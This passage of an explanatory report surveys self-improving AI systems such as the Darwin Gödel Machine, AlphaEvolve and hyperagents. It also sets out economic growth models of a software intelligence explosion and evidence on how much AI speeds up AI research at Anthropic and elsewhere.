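Later systems try out a change and measure the result. The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2024, starts with an improver, a program that uses a language model to write better programs for a set of tasks. The improver's score depends on how well those programs work. It then rewrites itself to raise that score, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Because the improver changes its own code, the design comes close to strong self-improvement. But Zhang and colleagues object that the score may not reflect the skills a system needs to improve itself, and that a system that seeks only immediate gains can get stuck.

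Their Darwin Gödel Machine avoids the first problem by using coding as both the task and the means of self-improvement. It started with a simple coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system chose an agent from its archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. This agent examined records of its own test attempts, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The system tested the new agent on 10 programming tasks, then on more if it did well, and archived every version that could still edit code.

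After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view and replace individual lines instead of whole files, to attempt a problem several times, and to have another model pick the best attempt. The archive mattered because some useful changes made an agent worse at first. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

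When Zhang and colleagues put the best agent's scaffold around a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for that model in the original scaffold. The improvement therefore carried over to a model other than the one that had produced it. They also ran a version in which the original agent made every change, so the agent making the changes never improved. Gains in that version soon tapered off. This is good evidence that earlier changes helped the system find later ones, although it does not show that progress accelerated.

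A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and its best agent only matched the best open-source agent that people had designed. Later systems have mostly refined the search. The Huxley Gödel Machine scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, because a mediocre agent may lead to excellent ones. The Mendel Gödel Machine compares how agents from different lines handled the same task and uses the differences to guide its edits.

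### Better code for other systems

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, improves many kinds of algorithms. A user provides a starting program and usually an evaluator. AlphaEvolve shows Google's Gemini models some of the best programs so far, and they suggest changes. AlphaEvolve then runs and scores the new programs and stores them for later rounds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations.

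Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports results on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Google's data centers use a scheduling rule it discovered, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

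The most relevant result for recursive self-improvement came from AlphaEvolve, which sped up one of Gemini's kernels, a small piece of code that runs constantly while a model trains. The kernel became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also reduced the work of optimizing such a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Because AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, Gemini had helped speed up its own training. But AlphaEvolve did not change its own search procedure, and people chose the problem.

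In 2025, AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, though other design tools independently found the same improvement. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of chips, which include a different circuit that it designed. Google DeepMind did not report how much these changes speed up AI research.

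Other developers soon built similar systems, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another open-source version, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. In July 2026, Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers (Beyer, 2026). These releases have made the method much easier to obtain, but they use the same basic loop.

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a simpler system called autoresearch. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit only if the model has improved. It then tries another edit. Karpathy (2026) introduced the project with a joke about a future in which the code has reached its 10,205th generation and no human can understand it. In the actual system, a person writes a file of instructions that tells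 the agent how to conduct the research.

Over two days, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made training faster. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, it trained 11% faster, Fortune (2026) reported. Gains found in small experiments can therefore carry over to a larger model. However, the agent was improving a different model, and its own weights and way of choosing experiments did not change.

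### A system that edits its own improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its agents, but people designed the procedure that determined what kind of improvement each agent looked for. That procedure worked for coding, where an agent that solves more tasks is probably also better at editing its own code. It would not work for poetry, because writing better poems does not make an agent better at revising its code.

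In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also made the improvement procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that performs a task and another that modifies the whole program, including itself. Among published systems that edit their own improvement procedure, hyperagents have the strongest evidence that the edits help.

The researchers first ran the system on two unrelated tasks at once. It predicted whether AI conferences had accepted particular papers, and it wrote reward functions, which are formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's movements as it learns. After 100 rounds, the best agents' predictions were correct 71% of the time, compared with 63% for an agent that people had designed. On the robot task, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 of a standard reward function. The agents had practised with rewards for walking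 and then had to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. They almost always taught it to jump, while agents from a hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often taught it only to stand tall.

The scores on predicting conference decisions started at zero because the original agent did not give its answers in the required format. Some of the early improvement was just learning that format, so the rise from zero exaggerates the progress.

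The researchers tested whether the system had become better at making improvements by moving its improvers to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They prevented the improvers from changing further and gave each 50 attempts to produce a better grader. The original improver typically produced no gain. Improvers that had developed on the conference and robot tasks produced graders that agreed with human experts 63% of the time. The figure was 62% when the researchers transferred only the improver, without the old task-solving part, so nearly all the benefit came from the improver.

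The improvers had added two general aids to themselves: a record of scores that showed whether recent changes were helping, and a memory with explanations and plans. In one memory entry, the system wrote that generation 55 had been the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, that generation 64 was more balanced, and that the next version should combine their strengths.

This passes both tests, because the changes lasted and made later improvements easier to find, even in a new field. But the advantage did not keep growing. In a longer test, the researchers let hyperagents modify themselves for 200 rounds of mathematics grading. Those that started with the experienced improver reached 64%, and those that started from scratch reached 61%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The experienced improver helped a lot early on but raised the final score little or not at all.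 This may be partly because gains become harder as scores rise. The researchers write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

Much of the system also stayed fixed. People chose the tasks and tests, a fixed rule selected which hyperagents would produce the next ones, and the weights of the underlying model never changed.

| System | What it changes | What stays fixed | Does the change last? | Does it raise the rate of later improvement? |
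|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | Its current answer | Weights and scaffold | No | No |
| Gödel machine | Any part of its code | Its hardware | Yes, in theory | Yes, in theory |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The code of its improver | Weights | Yes | That is its aim |
| SEAL | Its weights, by writing training data | Learning algorithm | Yes | Possibly, as it learns to write better training data |
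| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its scaffold | Weights, tests, choice of parents | Yes, even with a newer model | Yes, compared with a fixed improver |
| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms, training code, parts of chips | Its own search procedure | Yes | Slightly, through faster training of Gemini |
| Autoresearch | Training code for a small model | The agent that runs the experiments | Yes | Not shown |
| Hyperagents | Its scaffold, including its improver | Weights, tests, choice of parents | Yes, even on a new task | Yes at first, but with no clear advantage in a longer run |

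Zhang, Yuan and Zhang reviewed this field in 2026 and concluded that no deployed system had convincingly reached Yampolskiy's strong level. That judgment is reasonable if the strong level requires continued self-improvement. If a single change to the improver is enough, hyperagents have reached that level in a small, controlled setting.

### How small gains add up

There is therefore no sharp line between incremental and fundamental change, and the distinction depends on what counts as the method of improvement. A hyperagent's method includes both its memory and the language model that reads the memory and selects actions. The experiment improved the memory but did not change the model.

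*Levels of AI self-improvement*, an article on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI could reach a mild form of superintelligence without recursive improvement, by combining modest gains in its hardware, learning, code, goals and organization. If each of the five doubled the AI's effectiveness and the gains multiplied, it would be 32 times as effective. This could matter a great deal even if every source of improvement then ran out. It would differ from strong self-improvement, in which each gain helps the AI find new ones.

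AlphaEvolve's kernel falls between the two. Cutting training time by 1% does not change how anyone looks for improvements, but about 69 successive cuts of that size would halve it. Researchers could then perhaps try methods that had previously needed too much computing time, and the small changes together would have altered the research process.

However, the effect on research is usually smaller than the original gain. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models this by assuming that only part of an improvement in AI comes back as higher research productivity, and only after a delay. AlphaEvolve, for example, could benefit from the faster kernel only after engineers had installed the code, trained a new Gemini model and connected that model to the system.

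Measuring how much a change speeds up the next improvement is more useful than sorting changes into two groups. By that measure, the kernel had a small effect on a very large research program. The hyperagents' new improvers had a large effect, but on a small program, and nobody has yet shown an effect that large on a large one.

### What would show strong self-improvement

A convincing experiment would give several generations of improvers the same starting system, the same new tasks and the same amount of computing power, then measure how much work each generation needed to achieve a given improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a criterion of this kind. A system shows recursive gain if it helps to produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along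 a sequence of systems.

Suppose the first improver needs 100 hours to achieve a certain gain, the second 80, the third 64 and the fourth 51. Each generation needs about a fifth less time than the last, as we should expect from strong self-improvement. If the figures were 100, 80, 78 and 78, the system would have improved its method once and then stopped, like Yampolskiy's self-optimizing program. With only two generations, the experiment could not distinguish these cases.

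The researchers would also have to rule out other explanations, such as a newer language model or a larger computing budget. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) suggests two controls. The first keeps the original improver while everything else develops, to test whether revising the improver contributed anything. The second keeps the current improver but withholds the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs, to test whether that knowledge was responsible.

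The hyperagent experiments meet part of this standard because they include a fixed improver and separate the improver from the task-solving part. But the transfer test measured how well an improver produced better graders, and the harder question is how well it produced better improvers. The longer run allowed improvers to change themselves, but the advantage was not statistically significant.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that even clear gains over a few generations would not establish sustained acceleration. Researchers would also have to track how long each generation takes, what resources it uses and whether its gains carry over to other fields. An experiment in which the system also changed its model's weights would be the most informative, because it would have to train a new model in each generation. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left this step out of the Darwin Gödel Machine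 because training models takes so much computing power. Only a few companies could afford to run several generations with models near the frontier.

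## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

In Forethought's simple model, progress speeds up if better AI adds research effort faster than discoveries get harder. Economists describe these two effects with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research in general.

### A growth law for software

Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI gets out of a fixed amount of computing power. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Let L be research effort, such as the number of researchers. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use this form of the equation, with different letters:

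growth rate of S = k × L^a × S^(−b)

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent a measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If a were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results, so a is often lower. At a = 0.6, doubling the researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At b = 0.5, a team of constant size makes progress 0.71 times as fast after S has doubled.

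While people do the research, research effort L depends on hiring. For efficiency S to grow at a steady rate, L^a has to grow as fast as S^b, so efficiency doubles a/b times each time research effort doubles. The ratio a/b is r, the returns to research.

If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, research effort rises in proportion to S, so the growth rate varies as S^a × S^(−b) = S^(a−b). If r is above 1, a is larger than b and the growth rate rises as software improves. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, the growth rate falls. In all three cases, each doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the last.

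### Three worked cases

In all three cases, the first doubling takes six months and b is 0.5. Only the payoff to extra effort differs.

| a | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | What the equation predicts after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 3.7 years | Infinite efficiency after about 7.5 years |
| 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 19.8 months | Infinite efficiency after about 20 months |
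| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 7 years | Ever slower growth |

With a = 0.6, doubling S doubles the research effort, which makes research 1.52 times as fast. Harder ideas multiply that by 0.71, so research ends up 1.07 times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes about 0.933 times as long as the one before, so the doublings take 6 months, 5.6 months, 5.2 months and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 6/(1 − 0.933), or about 90 months.

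The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up, but the difference between a and b determines how sharply. With a = 0.12 and b = 0.1, r is still 1.2, yet the same series would take 36 years. Even in the slowing case, software becomes a thousand times more efficient in seven years, only two years more than if every doubling took six months.

### Why the equation fails before infinity

The equation allows a doubling to take an hour or even a second. With a = 1, the seventeenth doubling would take about 17 hours, and software would already be 65,000 times as efficient as at the start when it began. But researchers still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that the equation puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel,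 so with enough researchers it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes.

Efficiency also has a ceiling, because every task needs some minimum amount of computation. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* accounts for this by assuming that returns to research fall as software approaches its limits. Genewein and colleagues expect such obstacles to slow growth into an S-shaped curve long before the curve becomes vertical, but nobody knows how far off the slowdown is. The predicted date of infinity is therefore only the date by which a or b must have changed. An r above 1 today would mean that progress can speed up for a while.

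### Amdahl's law and growth spurts

The calculation so far assumes that AI does all of the research. If AI speeds up only a share p of the work by a factor of s, then by Amdahl's law the overall speedup is 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Progress that would otherwise keep accelerating can slow down if people still do part of the research. With a = 1 and b = 0.5 as before, each doubling of S means that the next needs 41% more work. If people do 10% of the research at their old pace and AI does the other 90% at a speed proportional to S, the first doubling makes research 82% faster, the second 69% and the third 53%, so progress accelerates. The fourth makes it only 36% faster, which is less than the 41% increase in work, so from then on each doubling takes longer than the one before.

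In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call such an episode a "growth spurt" and show that it can also come from the software itself. Suppose training a model has two necessary steps, and AI can improve only one of them. Once that step needs few resources, the other accounts for nearly all the resources used in training, and improving the first step further hardly helps. Some parts of the software also have little room to improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster, and least in designing new architectures.

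### Computing power as a second input

If hardware is fixed, adding automated researchers does not add computing power for experiments. Whether that matters depends on how easily extra thought can replace extra experiments. More researchers might design better tests, choose more promising ideas or learn more from small models. But if every idea needs a large test run, they will just wait longer for computing power.

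Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive what each range of values implies for an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware.

| Elasticity | What it means | Condition for an explosion |
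|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Labor can replace experiments | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Labor can partly replace them | r × labor's share of research above 1 |
| Below 1 | Experiments limit what labor can do | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |

The condition in the middle row can be hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing power, leaving one-third for labor, which cuts the effective r to a third of its value. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, r falls from 2 to 0.67. Each doubling then takes 12% longer than the last, whereas it would take 29% less time without the bottleneck.

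With an elasticity of zero, extra labor adds nothing, and the doublings take 6, 8.5 and 12 months. An explosion would then require a negative b. But if b were negative, a human team of constant size would also have made faster and faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

An elasticity below 1 limits research speed, but the limit may be high. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through an elasticity of about 0.83, at which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. At that rate, a month would bring two and a half years of progress at the old pace, until ideas became harder to find.

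### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

The bottleneck might also ease by itself, because better software means that experiments on models of a given ability need less compute. If the number of experiments doubles whenever the number of automated researchers does, the condition for an explosion is again that r is above 1, whatever the elasticity.

Efficiency gains let researchers run more experiments only if tests on models much smaller than the best one remain informative. If tests require models nearly as large as the best one, a company that uses each gain to train a more capable model with the same chips also needs more capable models for its tests, so it can run no more of them than before.

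The evidence is mixed on how large experiments must be to find algorithmic improvements. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most computing power to find and validate. A reader replied in a comment that researchers had originally found all three of the largest advances it discusses at tiny scale: the transformer, mixture of experts (which uses only part of a network for each word) and multi-query attention (which saves memory). According to the reader, each needed about as much computation as one modern AI chip performs in an hour, roughly a ten-millionth of a leading training run. The reader argued that an improvement does not have to work equally well in a small model, as long as small experiments can predict that it will work in a large one.

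That distinction is important, but three successes do not show how many other ideas looked good in small models and failed in large ones, and a company has to pay for those failures too.

The final training run may be a separate bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for pretraining have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some improvements therefore bring their full benefit only in larger models. If the number of chips stopped growing, there might be better algorithms that nobody could fully use. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have found methods suited to larger models because companies kept building them, and would look for different methods if hardware were fixed.

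### Estimates of r

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software and, for comparison, for the whole US economy.

| Field | Pace of progress | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | Efficiency up 55% a year | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | Doubling every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (practice needed) | Doubling every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
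| SAT solvers, which test whether logical conditions can all hold | Doubling every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan | Doubling every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| US economy | Productivity up 1.4% a year | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, if research has any effect |

Each range contains 90% of the probability. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, even though SAT solvers improved much more slowly than computer vision. The figures imply that the number of people publishing on SAT solvers grew by about 9% a year, compared with almost 90% for computer vision. A field with a high r improves a lot for each increase in effort, but it may still improve slowly if effort grows slowly.

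The chess estimate is based on the best data, with 255 measurements of the program's efficiency and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. The separate exponents, a = 0.39 and b = 0.48, are close to the slowing case above. If AI research resembled chess programming and AI did all of it, each doubling would take about 6% longer than the last. For each of the four software fields below chess in the table, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress and used the number of published authors as a rough measure of effort.

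Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* adds that some of these figures measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The growth law depends on how much computing power a finished AI needs to run, since that determines how many AI researchers the available chips can support. The vision data measure how much computing power a model needs for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much practice it needs. Epoch AI concluded that r above 1 was very plausible but that the evidence for an explosion through software alone was not strong. Forethought puts more weight on the higher estimates, partly because the efficiency figures don't count the more capable models that developers can build when training takes less computing power.

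To estimate r for language models, Ho and Whitfill divided the growth of efficiency by the growth of OpenAI's research inputs after the release of ChatGPT. By their figures, efficiency grew about threefold a year, computing power about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold, which gives an r of about 0.96. If computing power for experiments then stayed fixed and the elasticity were 1, the effective r would be only about 0.3.

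There are two reasons to doubt this number. First, OpenAI also benefits from research done elsewhere. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies' own, so including it would lower the growth of inputs and raise r. Second, dividing one growth rate by another is reliable only when both are steady. For chess, this method gives 2.4, nearly three times the estimate from the full data.

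### Estimates of substitutability

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from the amounts of each that companies used. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers, so if companies respond by using far more computing power per employee, the two are probably good substitutes.

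Their first model counts raw computing power and gives an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Their second counts the experiments a company could run near the size of its best model, which have become more expensive as those models have grown. It gives an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same data therefore imply that labor can replace computing power easily or not at all, depending on what counts as an experiment.

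Whitfill and Wu report that further checks gave similar results. But in one check, calculating chip prices differently moved the first estimate from above the threshold (2.58) to below it (0.89).

They also had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always one-third of what a company used to train its released models. Epoch AI has since estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An incorrect ratio would not change the elasticity if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The study is useful mainly for identifying the question that has to be settled, which is whether research needs experiments near the largest scale.

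### Two models from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking how much research effort rises when models improve, without explaining why. Their test is for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. It multiplies r by two other quantities, the percentage gain in research effort from more capable AI and the percentage gain in capability from more efficient software. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

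They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. In past data, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. Research effort would then have to roughly triple over those seven points to keep pace with the growing difficulty, or increase by about 15% per point.

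The actual gain so far appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have taken roughly a tenfold gain in productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this estimate is too high.

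This is weak evidence that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, because plausible changes to the inputs reverse the result. In one estimate the economists cite, efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below the 9%. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If total research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the threshold is higher. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which coding agents became much more useful, so the latest models may add more per point. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

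Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. The loop requires only AI that is good at improving algorithms, so AI could keep improving at work that is easy to check without improving as quickly at everything else. Selling AI services could also pay for more chips, which would strengthen the loop. A self-sustaining acceleration that includes hardware is therefore easier to reach than one through software alone, though new chips take longer to arrive.

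*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* expresses the threshold as a reproduction number, a term better known from epidemics. Suppose an AI improvement could make research 6% more productive, but only half of that benefit, or 3%, survives testing, review and integration into the next system. If the same improvement makes further progress 2% harder, the reproduction number is 3/2, or 1.5. A small extra gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle if the number is above 1, and its effect shrinks over successive cycles if the number is below 1. If the whole benefit survives, the growth law gives a reproduction number of a/b, which is r.

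The delay between cycles limits the pace. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, an extra gain can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, however many researchers there are. More money or staff can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so a steep rise in benchmark scores does not show that the loop has passed the threshold. A loop that has only just passed it may look like ordinary progress.

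The paper simulates the time from general intelligence to superintelligence, which it arbitrarily places at 50% and 80% of the way to a fixed limit. Without feedback, the step takes 72 years. If the reproduction number never reaches the threshold of 1, feedback still shortens the step to 53 years. When the number peaks slightly above 1, the step takes 12 years, and when it peaks at about 5, less than six months. Whenever the number rises above 1, it falls below 1 again near the limit. The length of the step depends heavily on the strength of the feedback, which nobody has measured, so these figures are not forecasts.

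The threshold can also apply to a group of developers. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, neither can sustain an acceleration alone. But if each also passes on enough of its improvements to add 0.4 to the other's number, their combined reproduction number is 1.1, and they can sustain an acceleration together.

### The measurement that would decide the matter

Testing successive models on the same starting code, as in the proposed test for strong self-improvement, shows how much the models have improved but not how much harder the next improvement has become. To measure both, a company could randomly assign each team either last year's model or this year's, and either last year's training code or this year's. With equal staff, time and chips, every team would try to make training 10% more efficient.

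Suppose teams with the old model and the old code need 100 hours to make an improvement of a given size. With the new model and the old code they need 60, which shows how much the model helps. With the new model and the new code they need 80, because researchers have already made the easiest improvements. That is still less than 100, so the next improvement has become easier. If they needed 120 hours instead of 80, the growing difficulty would have outweighed the benefit of the better model.

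Giving some teams twice the computing power would show how much chips limit the result. Ho and Whitfill propose a similar experiment with randomly assigned computing budgets, and tests of how well findings from small models carry over to large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper first step, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

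The improvements would also have to work in a full-sized model. The company would need to repeat the experiment with each new generation, because a and b can change as AI takes over more of the work and the easier improvements run out.

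## How much AI already speeds up AI research

The evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes mostly from AI companies' own records and staff, and since November 2026 also from an outside assessment of Anthropic. No company has published an experiment that randomly assigns models and training code to research teams. Some of the evidence concerns uplift, which is how much more a person or team produces with AI than without it, and the rest concerns acceleration, which is how much faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier period. An engineer who finishes a week's work in a day has an uplift of five, but if the training run that uses the new code is still a month away, the next model may arrive hardly any sooner.

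### Code share and volume

Code is the easiest output to count but the weakest evidence of how much AI speeds up research. Based on its records, Anthropic attributed more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026 to Claude. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic put the share for September at over 90%, according to Infobae.

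AI can write a high share of the code without speeding up the work much. If an engineer who used to type 100 lines a day now asks Claude for the same 100 lines, AI's share is 100%, but the engineer may be no faster. The volume of code is a little more informative. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then reached 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 and, according to the October filing, over 45 times that level in the third.

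Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed. The company also had Claude review old changes to its codebase, and found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Claude can therefore improve code as well as add to it, but a count of lines does not measure those improvements.

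### From lines of code to research output

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated what eight times as much code would mean for a researcher's whole output. The simplest version of the calculation treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa puts at one half. If code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

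Kwa then varied the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily code can replace other research work. The uplift stayed close to 2.8 because researchers can choose how to spend their time. If code is a poor substitute, they move on to other work once coding gets faster, so coding must become about 23 times faster for them to write eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time on it, and coding need only become about five times faster.

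That stability arises only because the number happens to be eight. The same equations give a much wider range for the 45-fold figure in the October filing.

| How easily code replaces other research work | Uplift from 8 times as much code | Uplift from 45 times as much code |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| Partly (elasticity 1) | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| Well (elasticity 2) | 2.91 | 12.2 |

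The larger figure is therefore harder to interpret than the smaller one. The lowest estimate in the last column implies that Anthropic's engineers now spend about 4% of their time on coding, and the highest implies about 96%, so data on how they divide their time would narrow the range.

All these estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, but AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, near the middle of that range, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. In a version of Kwa's model where AI helps most with unimportant code, this lowers the uplift to about 2. People also write things they would not have bothered with before, such as a web page for watching agents at work, and some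 write more code because it has become fun.

Kwa still considers an uplift below 2 unlikely and gives a central estimate of about 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush thinks an uplift of 2 is plausible but doubts that a single measure can establish it. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much real code as before. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. Kwa replies that AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, so wordiness cannot explain most of the rise since then. This does not answer Rush's point about low-value code, which becomes easier to produce with every new model.

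Even an accurate estimate of uplift would not show how much faster research is going, because research also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that research speed is proportional to researcher uplift^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and an uplift of about 3.5 doubles its speed. This could explain why Anthropic reported in April that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling, even though its engineers were producing several times as much code.

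### What staff report

Surveys cover the whole job, including work that produces no code. In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, though Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower. By Greenblatt's rule, a fourfold uplift would have made research 2.1 times as fast, which does not fit what the company reported a month later.

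According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as well off without any AI if each technical employee could do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The article considers a gain that large very unlikely.

People may overestimate how much AI speeds up their work partly because they count work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on them, so Claude did not save the company four years of labor.

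In a survey, METR (2026) tried to separate AI's effect on how fast people work from its effect on the value of their work. Respondents, who included a wide range of engineers and researchers, reported that AI made them three times as fast at the median, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and forecast that this would rise to 2.5 times by March 2027.

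Anthropic had also used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to support its conclusions about automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. By October, Anthropic employees voting with emoji in informal Slack polls said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The rise from 4 to 12 in seven months suggests that the models had become more helpful, but neither number is a reliable measure of how much.

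### Trials with developers

METR compared such impressions with measured speed in its early-2025 trial. Experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. AI made the developers about 20% slower, although they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

That result is dated, since the developers used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kwa also attributes part of their error to inexperience with AI. But the result is still the best evidence that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds up or slows down their work. It also casts some doubt on the later survey, whose respondents estimated from memory that AI had raised the value of their work by 30% in the same period, although they were different people doing different jobs.

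METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but developers chose which tasks to enter, and many no longer wanted to work without AI. If they held back the tasks where AI helped most, the trial would have underestimated the speedup. The developers' reluctance suggests that AI had become more useful since the first trial, but it doesn't show how much more, since people may also prefer a tool because it makes the work more pleasant. METR (2026) proposed running shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and recording how developers use AI in their ordinary work.

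### Controlled research tasks

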